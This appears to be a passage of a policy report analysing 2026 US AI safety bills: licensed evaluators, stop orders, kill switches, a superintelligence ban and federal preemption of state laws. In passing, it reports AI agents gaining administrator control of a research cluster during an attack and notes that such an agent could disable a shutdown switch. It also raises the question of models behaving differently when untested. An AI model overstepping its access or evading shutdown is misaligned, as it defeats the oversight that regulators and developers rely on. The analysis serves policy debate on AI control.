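#### Licensed evaluators

Private "independent verification organizations", licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would evaluate very large developers. They would have access to a developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would examine the models it uses internally as well as those it sells. At least every six months, the evaluator would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the evaluator would have another seven to judge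 whether that response is adequate.

The evaluator has to decide whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is weaker than ordinary negligence law, and it allows more danger from more useful models. Suppose a model will bring $200 billion in benefits and carries $20 billion in expected catastrophic damage, and a safeguard costing $50 million would halve the damage. Under Learned Hand's negligence test, the company should add the safeguard, because $50 million would prevent $10 billion in expected harm. The model would be acceptable under the bill without the safeguard, because its benefits already exceed the expected damage.

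#### Orders to stop

The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover developing a model or using it internally, so it could have applied to the research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. Aides described the Senate draft's blocking power as covering only releases.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. Before issuing the order, the secretary normally has to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if there is no time. After receiving the order, the company has ten days to request a hearing, at which the department must justify the order. The secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model suspended for longer, the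 secretary has to issue a final order with written findings. That order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings.

A company could not go to court until the secretary issued a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days before a judge reviewed the evidence. The federal district court in Washington could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard that favors the government.

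The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, any model that carries such a risk today qualifies, even if the disaster is years away. A judge might read "imminent" more strictly, because the word would otherwise add almost nothing. The sponsors could avoid the dispute by defining how soon the harm has to be.

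A company that breaks the reporting or evaluation rules would face a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The fine for violating a stop order would be up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The U.S. Attorney General could bring cases, and state attorneys general who sign up to receive the companies' reports could sue over violations of the reporting and evaluation rules.

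#### Trahan's November revisions

On November 19, Trahan proposed revisions on independent evaluators, corrective orders and an Office of AI Security. The July text was weak on all three. It required a company to respond to its evaluator's recommendations but listed no penalty for rejecting them. The government's only strong remedy was a stop order, which required a finding of imminent catastrophe. A corrective order could make a company fix a serious but less urgent problem.

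The July bill also did little to set up the new under secretary's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, predicted an "unprepared, underpowered office". The bill's text supports that concern, because it gives the under secretary 180 days to write several sets of rules but provides no funding except a fee to cover the cost of registering large developers. Creating an Office of AI Security would solve part of the problem if Congress also paid for staff.

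### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing program

Under S. 2938, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill, the federal government would run the tests itself. The bill also covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it has no tiers for company size. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the department materials that could include code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*.

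The Senate bill would bar a developer that did not comply from deploying its system and fine it at least $1 million a day, a figure that LegisLetter's *S. 2938* also highlights. The House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cap ordinary fines at $1 million per violation per day.

The ban on deployment applies to a company that refuses to take part, whatever the tests would have found. If the company with the dangerous biological model from the earlier example cooperated fully and the department confirmed the danger, the department would still need some other law to block the release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the arrangement as "pre-market approvals", which overstates the department's power under the bill.

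The sponsors evidently saw the program as a first stage, because the energy secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days of enactment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, described Hawley's legislation as covering national security, civil liberties and labor protections. The FRONTIER Act covers only catastrophic risk, so a model that put many people out of work but physically harmed nobody would fall only within the Hawley-Blumenthal program's scope.

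### Kill switches, a ban and a safety board

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill would require powerful frontier models to have a kill switch. Solender specifies that a human would have to be able to activate it, so an automatic safeguard alone would not be enough. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, Roll Call reported. Solender, who describes the bill only briefly, mentions no fine for companies that don't build a switch.

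John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill in the Senate on September 16. Like Lieu and Moran's bill, it would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism, and the engineering could be almost identical, but the company would control the mechanism. If the government considered a model dangerous and the company disagreed, the government's judgment would prevail under Lieu and Moran's bill, while the company could keep the model running under Kennedy's.

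Sanders had a bill to ban artificial superintelligence outright, according to Stanciuc. Unlike anything in the other bills, the ban would prohibit a superintelligent model even if its developer had tested it thoroughly and built a reliable kill switch.

A separate Democratic bill would create an AI Safety Board and give it access to models 45 days before release, compared with the voluntary 30 days in Trump's June order. A fixed period helps a company plan its release and gives testers a chance to find problems before the public has the model. Forty-five days may still be too short to answer the hardest questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects no sign of testing.

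The newest proposal was the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on November 19, the same day as Trahan's revisions. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promotes the proposal as broad and bipartisan. An outline can attract supporters before anyone has to defend exact wording, but a committee cannot mark up an outline, and only about six weeks of that Congress remained.

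The table groups the proposals by their main forms of control. The FRONTIER Act appears more than once because it combines several of them.

| Form of control | Proposal | What it would do | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | FRONTIER Act | Make developers publish model reports and safety frameworks, and report serious incidents | Commerce |
| Testing | FRONTIER Act | Make very large developers hire licensed private evaluators | Commerce, through licensing |
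| Testing | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Make developers take part in federal testing | Energy |
| Testing | AI Safety Board bill | Give the board access to models 45 days before release | A new board |
| Power to stop | FRONTIER Act | Allow orders suspending development, release or internal use | Commerce |
| Power to stop | Lieu-Moran bill | Require a kill switch and allow federal shutdown orders | Homeland Security |
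| Power to stop | Kennedy bill | Require a shutdown mechanism | The developer |
| Prohibition | Sanders bill | Ban superintelligence | — |
| Outline only | SAFE AI Act | Broad safety legislation | — |

### Is disclosure enough?

Under the White House accord, a company that writes its own safety framework can promise very little and still comply. Obernolte and Trahan address this by having the under secretary set minimum requirements for every framework and having evaluators judge whether a very large developer's framework is adequate. Developers in the middle tier would face only the minimum requirements and a yearly audit, so their obligations would depend heavily on the rules written in the first 180 days.

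Companies could also black out trade secrets, cybersecurity details and the mechanisms they use to prevent risks. Some redaction is necessary, because a full description of a model's filters would help people get around them. But outside researchers would need the same details to judge whether a safeguard works. The bill would give the under secretary an unredacted copy, so officials could check the details withheld from the public.

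In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed much of the bill but objected that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The objection is mostly right, although the bill does let any member of the public, presumably including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident. But a false statement in a safety report doesn't count as one, the under secretary doesn't have to read what the public submits, and the bill doesn't protect employees from being fired for reporting. The omission is strange, because much of what the public learned about AI companies in September came from their own staff.

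Other critics of regulation worried about the burden on business. Rep. Jay Obernolte responded in a statement from his office that the act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". The thresholds support his claim, since a startup that adapts someone else's model will rarely come near 10^26 operations. But the bill also counts the computing used for the original model, so a small company that substantially modifies a frontier model could have reporting duties, though it would still avoid the audits and evaluators.

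The thresholds also leave out some dangerous models. The small biological model described earlier would probably fall outside both the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that the under secretary could raise the House bill's thresholds but not lower them. That conflicts with the bill's instruction to account for advances in efficiency, because the thresholds might have to fall as developers learn to build the same abilities with fewer operations.

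### Private evaluators or government testers

Obernolte and Trahan's bill relies on an industry that barely exists. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that there is no independent private market for checking AI models yet, so the government must do the work at first and hand it over gradually, if at all. Under the July text, very large developers would have to hire an evaluator within a year after the under secretary licenses the first one with capacity for the work. If no suitable organization applies, or the under secretary is slow to approve one, the duty would never begin. Congress's auditors would report on this market every year, but the bill sets no date by which the government has to step in.

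The company would also choose and pay its evaluator. Credit rating agencies had the same arrangement with the banks whose products they rated before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave many bad investments excellent ratings. The bill has some protection against this. The under secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules, and must revoke an evaluator's license if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator warned about the problem and the company failed to fix it. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organizations might take the job without that immunity, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. With it, however, an evaluator's main reason to be strict would be the risk of losing its license.

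Some of the distrust of private evaluation comes from how much access the companies have in Washington. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same week as the June House draft, while Sam Altman was meeting congressional leaders. The timing explains why critics would look closely at any provision that lets companies pick their examiners, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI influenced the draft.

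Supporters of the bill think the flexibility is worth the risk. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far for governing these risks. He liked that it licenses organizations to judge a company's precautions instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. Evaluators could update their methods as models change, and several could try different approaches. But federal scientists can also update their methods, so this is a weak argument for using private testers.

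Hawley and Blumenthal's bill avoids the conflict of interest by having the government do the testing, but capacity is a problem. The bill gives the Energy Department three months to start testing the world's most advanced systems and provides no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill. The commentary also objected that the bill amounts to regulation in practice. It gives the department no formal oversight of developers, but compulsory disclosure backed by large fines would be "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort".

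Hawley's description of the bill as "a little more process" around tests the administration was already doing is a partial answer to this, but it understates fines of at least $1 million a day. The commentary is probably also right that the bill leads toward a permanent system, since it orders the department to propose one. But the department could not introduce that system without a vote in Congress, which by then would have test results it lacked in 2026.

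### Who would use a kill switch, and when

A kill switch works only if someone knows there is a reason to use it. OpenAI's leaders did not understand for weeks what their agents were doing, so the bills by Lieu and Moran and by Kennedy would have done little about the Hugging Face attack unless they also required better monitoring. The FRONTIER Act's incident reports would be a useful addition, because the government cannot order a shutdown over an incident it does not know about.

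A switch might also fail when used. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, and an agent with such access could disable a shutdown program running on the same machines. Developers would have to keep the switch where the model cannot access it. The problem is worse for models with downloadable weights, because anyone who runs a copy on their own computer can remove the switch. The FRONTIER Act's stop orders cover modified versions of a suspended model, but in practice they are unenforceable against an anonymous user abroad.

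A shutdown switch can still be useful, because most people use the leading American models through the developer's own servers, where a shutdown works quickly, as Anthropic showed in June. Requiring a switch would also make companies find out whether it works before they need it.

The choice between government and company control is harder. Models now run inside hospitals, banks and software used by millions of people, so an official who shut one down by mistake could cause a different kind of disaster. Officials could also abuse the power, and Pete Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic made that fear realistic. Kennedy's approach avoids both dangers, but it leaves the decision with a company that would lose customers by stopping and might expect its rivals to carry on. If Coxon was right about the competitive pressure, the more valuable a model is, the less likely its company is to shut it down.

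Lieu and Moran can answer that objection better than Kennedy can, because their bill covers a company that refuses. They could address the fear of abuse by adopting the FRONTIER Act's requirements of written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date for every order.

### The trouble with banning superintelligence

Sanders's ban would have to apply before anyone built the system it forbids. Developers often do not know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it, so a company could break the ban before learning that it had built a superintelligence. A workable ban would probably need to limit something that can be measured before training, such as computing power. But a limit low enough to be safe could outlaw ordinary models, and a higher one might fail as training became more efficient.

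Supporters of a ban can reply that testing has the same problem in a more dangerous form. If nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, a regulator that waits for test results may be too late to use them. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence strengthens this reply. Supporters could also cite the companies themselves, since Stanciuc reported that Dario Amodei said the industry must slow down and that Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

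But slowing down is different from stopping for good, and none of those executives was endorsing Sanders's bill. A ban would also apply only in the United States, so Johnson's argument about China is stronger against it than against the other proposals. The idea might be more useful as a conditional rule, closer to licensing a dangerous product than to banning it. Developers would not be allowed to go beyond a certain level until they had shown that they could control the result.

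### Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security or a new board

Congress could combine many of the duties in these bills, because a company could publish a framework, let Energy Department scientists test its model and build a kill switch without breaking any of the proposed laws. It would be much harder to combine the bills' powers to issue orders.

The FRONTIER Act would make its stop order the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable unless the law authorizing it expressly referred to the act. If Congress also passed the Lieu-Moran bill without such a reference, a company could ignore a Homeland Security shutdown order based on imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors of the two bills would have to decide which department had precedence.

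The clause would only partly protect companies from the kind of sudden orders they complained about in June. It applies when the government acts on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration could restrict a model through export controls and cite national security more generally, as it did with Anthropic. A company would then have to prove in court that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason for the restriction.

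Trahan said in September that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", and not "buried inside the national security apparatus", Roll Call reported. Her criticism fits the NSA's classified threshold under Trump's June order. Under her bill, companies would publish redacted versions of their evaluators' reports, and the department would publish its final stop orders. But the bill exempts the evaluators' reports held by Commerce from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, so journalists could not use that law to see what a company had redacted.

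The Commerce Department already has the federal government's main AI testing center and experience with technical standards. It also exists largely to promote American business, so a commerce secretary who suspended a leading product would be acting against much of the department's usual work. The bill worsens this tension by giving the secretary final say over stop orders, even if the under secretary for AI security disagrees. The secretary also appoints the under secretary without Senate confirmation.

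In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added to the doubts about Commerce's independence. It reported that officials at the testing center, CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House can direct the people who test models, moving the work away from the security agencies does not guarantee the openness that Trahan promised.

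The case for the Department of Energy is strongest on weapons, where its national laboratories have the expertise that Maria Cantwell wanted to use. Biometric Update also pointed to the department's supercomputers and its expertise in high-performance computing and national security research. These strengths would worry Trahan, because weapons laboratories do much of their work in secret. The department also has little experience regulating a consumer industry, though under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill it would mostly test products and advise Congress.

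Homeland Security has the most obvious connection to the summer's break-ins. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect the country's networks, and the June order made it responsible for the classified tests, along with the Treasury and the NSA. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described the agency as "in tatters". The administration had cut its staff by a third, pushed out nearly all its senior career officials, and wanted to cut another $700 million from its budget. CISA had also had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office. Shutdown orders require quick technical judgment, and Lieu and Moran would give responsibility for them to a department that had just lost many of the people who could provide that judgment.

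A new board could be designed for the job, with no industry to promote and no existing mission to defend. But it would start without staff, laboratories or procedures while AI companies kept releasing models. Its independence would depend on who appointed its members and how easily a president could remove them. If the president regarded AI risk as a hoax, those rules could matter more than the board's place outside the existing departments.

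The agencies could divide the work. Energy's scientists could run classified weapons tests and send the results to Commerce, while CISA handled reports of cyberattacks. This would make better use of what each department knows than any of these bills does alone. It would still require one official with clear authority to stop a model and, preferably, a duty to respond when the testers find something serious. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. It requires an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but it does not require the secretary to act.

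## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

By the fall of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models, but Congress had not. Congress therefore had to decide whether any federal bill would override the state laws. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, had predicted in March that this would be "one of the most difficult things that we navigate", according to NPR.

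### Floors and ceilings

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides, or "preempts", state law when the two conflict. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it preempts. If it doesn't, judges can still set aside a state law when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or when federal rules cover a subject so fully that they leave no room for state law.

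A federal floor is a minimum standard that lets states require more. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and many states require much more. A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more. Since 1978, federal law has barred states from regulating airline fares and routes.

A single law can set a ceiling on some subjects and a floor on others. Congress can also bar states from regulating something even if it sets no federal rules of its own. It came close to doing that for AI in 2025.

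### The moratorium and the 99-1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had, because the clause violated states' rights.

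Ted Cruz was the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. The Senate version would have lasted five years and was linked to federal broadband funding, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked John Thune and Mike Johnson to remove it, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from the bill.

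Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, so Cruz must have voted to strike his own proposal. The count therefore overstates how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Later that month, Cruz told reporters the moratorium would "absolutely" come back.

The moratorium had no federal rules attached. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, pointed out that Congress would still have been free to write some. But Congress had already been free to do so for years, and a moratorium would have removed one of the industry's main reasons to ask for a federal law, its wish to escape state laws.

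Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December they failed to attach it to the defense bill.

### Trump's order and the White House framework

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states on the grounds that their laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal rules or are otherwise unlawful. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband money.

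The order also directed White House advisers to recommend a federal law preempting state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026). The advisers could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

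A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force would have to win in court. That would be hard for a law on frontier models, because Congress had passed no statute on the subject that it could conflict with. The argument that state laws interfere with interstate commerce had also become weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the pork sold in California comes from other states. A lawsuit could still make a state hesitate, but only an act of Congress could reliably preempt state laws.

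The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. A week later Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, said the aim was for Congress to send Trump a bill that year. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* described the framework as loose and reported that Republicans were divided over copyright, data centers and protecting children online.

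On June 4, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. It combined preemption of state AI laws with new federal duties for developers. But the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That skepticism was a problem for any bill that needed votes from both parties, because Democrats had little reason to give up state laws without strong federal rules in exchange.

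### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main requirement is that each large developer write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan describing how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Judging by the summary in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the thresholds for deaths and damage are about the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The plan must also cover cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, internal governance and incident response.

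A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. She had negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, though New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It would not take effect until January 1, 2027.

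Illinois had enacted a similar law, SB 315, by October, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. SB 315 differs mainly in requiring independent audits, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted when the measure was still a bill.

None of these laws sets a common standard for how safe a model must be. California can punish a company for ignoring its own plan but, like the White House accord, lets the company decide how much to promise. The American Enterprise Institute's report nevertheless described mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California was still working out how to apply its law more than a year after passing it, and its decisions could influence AI policy well beyond the state.

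### One California duty under five proposals

Suppose SB 53 requires a company to publish its plan for preventing its models from helping people make biological weapons or from carrying out cyberattacks, and Congress then passes one of the federal proposals. The table shows what would probably happen to that requirement.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | California's duty to publish the plan |
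|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Laws specifically regulating AI development | Three years | Replaced by a similar federal duty, but could return |
| FRONTIER Act, July | "New" duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No end date | Probably displaced |
| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune draft, September | Laws on certain model risks | Not reported | Probably unenforceable for biological weapons, unclear for cyberattacks |
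| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | No stronger state laws | — | Survives |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | No stronger state laws | — | Survives |

#### The June draft

The Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate AI development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that these could include all three state laws on frontier AI. Developers would still have had to publish a plan, because the draft contained its own version of that requirement.

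*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, described this as "federalizing" the state laws. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal version, an arrangement her office compared to the Clean Air Act. The comparison partly weakens her case, because the Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits on factories and power plants.

The draft would also have overridden parts of other California laws without an equivalent replacement. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data, and the draft would have ended that duty for smaller developers. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video. The draft would have overridden part of that law and directed NIST to write voluntary standards instead.

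The preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said this would force Congress to stay engaged. Companies would want an extension and states would want their powers back, so both would have a reason to negotiate again.

#### The July bill

The FRONTIER Act covers fewer kinds of state law but drops the three-year limit. The bill, as published by the House, bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The disclosure area includes the "policies, procedures, frameworks, or practices" that a developer uses to manage catastrophic risks, which is almost exactly what SB 53 requires companies to publish.

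California would have two arguments for keeping at least part of its duty. The bill does not define "new", so the state could say that an obligation dating from 2025 is not new, or that a duty matching the federal one adds nothing. A judge might be reluctant to accept either claim, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 as one of the clause's targets. California's better argument is that the clause covers disclosing a plan, while SB 53 also requires a company to follow it. The state might therefore lose the power to make a company publish its plan but keep the power to punish the company for breaking it.

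The clause would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have a year after that to publish their first federal plan. For up to a year, neither California nor the federal government might be able to require one. For some companies, the gap could be permanent, because SB 53 covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the federal duty applies only to those that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A company that spent less would have no federal duty to publish a plan, and no state could impose one.

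ARI raised the timing problem in July. It also warned that courts might apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The bill's wording partly supports this warning. Its section on incident reporting refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to frontier models or catastrophic risk. If a state required the developer of a small medical AI to report errors that injured patients, the developer could argue that Congress had forbidden the state to require this.

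The bill preserves laws that apply to everyone, laws protecting children, rules on how businesses and other users deploy AI, and states' control over their own purchases. Those exceptions would protect most state AI laws, but probably not a reporting duty aimed specifically at developers.

#### The Senate draft

Rozen reported that the Senate draft would have overridden state laws on certain risks, such as nuclear and biological weapons. If the final list of risks had included only those two, California could no longer have enforced the part of a company's plan about pathogens but might still have enforced the part about cyberattacks. Companies would probably have found it odd for two governments to regulate one plan, and might have preferred a longer list.

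A longer list of preempted risks would have been worse for California unless the federal duties covered the same risks. If Congress had preempted state laws on cyberattacks but required precautions only against biological and nuclear weapons, the states would have lost their rules on the danger that led to the summer's hearings. No public account of the draft says whether the federal duties would have covered every preempted risk.

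#### The November and December proposals

By December, Trahan had changed her position. Her revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

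Under these bills the company would have to satisfy both California and the federal government. If their requirements were similar, it could write one plan that met the stricter rule on each point. For incident reports, SB 53 already lets California designate an equivalent federal rule that companies can follow instead of the state's.

Trahan's bill may have lost its Republican sponsor because of her change. She was still in talks with Obernolte in early December, but he had not formally signed on to the revised version.

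### How much of a patchwork?

Supporters of preemption say companies cannot follow dozens of different laws. Cammack said at an Axios event in March that companies could not "have a framework for 50 different states and really survive". Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, has supported broad bans on state AI regulation. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the July bill because it offered uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

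State laws on AI in general do form a patchwork. Lawmakers in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, and dozens passed. A company selling hiring software, for example, may face different discrimination rules in each state where its customers operate, and a small company may not be able to afford lawyers in all of them.

Differences between state laws are much less of a problem for frontier models. Only three states had laws specifically on these models' catastrophic risks, and those laws have a lot in common. The federal sponsors also borrowed heavily from them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft largely shared the state laws' definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk. The remaining differences seem manageable for the companies. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will usually meet California's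 15-day deadline as well.

The July bill would have solved the smallest part of the problem, because it would have replaced three similar laws that apply to some of the world's richest companies but left most of the varied state rules on how businesses use AI in place. A much broader preemption clause could simplify those rules, but it would also displace the protections that states most want to keep.

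Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology industry group, complained that "a creep of blue state laws" was becoming a national standard by default. Developers rarely train a separate model for each state, so a requirement in California alone can change the product that people use in Texas, even though Texans can't vote in California. On this argument, if one rule is going to apply to the whole country, Congress has a better claim to set it than California's legislature.

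That is a good reason for Congress to write a national standard, but a weak reason to block state laws before the standard exists. Kovacevich himself said in June that there seemed to be "little energy being spent on actually writing those standards".

Tillis connected the patchwork of state laws to competition with China, telling The Dispatch in 2025 that "they're not doing this on a province level". But Shenzhen and Shanghai both adopted local AI regulations in 2022, mainly to promote the industry.

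### What the states would give up

Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, argued that Congress had "fiddled" under the influence of technology lobbyists while Texas, Florida and Utah acted. He feared that a broad ban on state regulation would lead to no regulation at all. Congress's record since 2023 supports him, as it had produced several AI safety bills and passed none.

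Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worried that even if Congress passed a federal framework, states might not be able to go further on matters such as consumer safety. Her objection applies even to a good federal law, because Congress amends technology laws slowly, and a rule that seems strict when it passes can be weak five years later. If the federal law barred stricter state rules, a state that noticed the problem first could not fix it.

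The July clause would also have stopped a state from responding to a future disaster with stronger rules on audits or disclosure. This may matter more than the loss of the existing laws, since SB 53 is modest and several of the federal bills would require more of developers than California does. The coalition of advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate in September wanted a federal floor partly so that states could still pass stronger rules.

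States can also try ideas before Congress adopts them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described them as "laboratories of democracy" for AI law. The Illinois audit requirement is an example, because Obernolte and Trahan proposed a more demanding version for the whole country. But the same models are sold in every state, so nobody can learn whether audits make AI safer by comparing accident rates in Illinois and Ohio. States can still show whether companies are able to comply with a rule and whether officials learn anything useful from the reports.

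Some groups would accept a compromise. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, praised the July bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. ARI would allow narrow preemption on certain conditions. Delaying the preemption clause until companies had published their federal plans would have closed the one-year gap while keeping a national standard. This delay would not satisfy Alvarez, because states still could not go further once the clause took effect.

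### Why the parties split

Republicans usually favor both lighter regulation of business and more power for the states. On most subjects these preferences lead to the same vote, but on AI they conflict because some states have used their power to regulate it. Cruz and Scalise prioritized lighter regulation, while Greene and the 17 governors prioritized state power.

Republican states also had their own AI laws to protect. Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Members from states with no AI law have little to lose at home from preemption. Josh Hawley had another reason to oppose the 2025 moratorium. He expected AI to destroy jobs on a huge scale and wanted government to be able to respond.

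Democrats were divided too, though less evenly. Many opposed preemption because California and New York had gone further than Congress. But Trahan, Peters and Suhas Subramanyam sponsored the July bill. Subramanyam called it imperfect and said Congress needed something that could pass. Giving up three transparency laws in exchange for federal orders to stop dangerous models could be a good trade for a Democrat who thinks a catastrophe is possible within a few years, but one who doubts that Trump's Commerce Department would ever issue such an order would see it as a bad trade.

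Members of Congress from California disagreed about whether federal law should override their state's AI law. Obernolte, a Republican, and Peters, a Democrat, sponsored a bill aimed at displacing it, while Schiff, a Democrat, wrote one that would keep it.

The opponents of preemption also wanted to protect different things. Cochrane cared most about children and families, Hawley about workers, and the AI safety groups about catastrophic risk. After the moratorium failed, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was easy to agree "on what we don't want" and harder to agree on what to do instead. These groups would unite against almost any bill with a broad ban on state laws. A narrower ban could divide them, since a conservative who mainly wants to keep Utah's child-safety laws has little reason to fight for California's rules on frontier models.

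## Why this bill was seen as the only route before 2027, and how it stalled

The idea that Congress had only one realistic chance to pass an AI safety law before 2027 comes from a Semafor article of September 10. In it, Gold reported that her sources considered the Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune bill "the only viable option to stand a chance before 2027" and that the senators might introduce it the following week. They did not, and on September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar both told Semafor that there would be no committee action before the election.

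### Two claims about the bill

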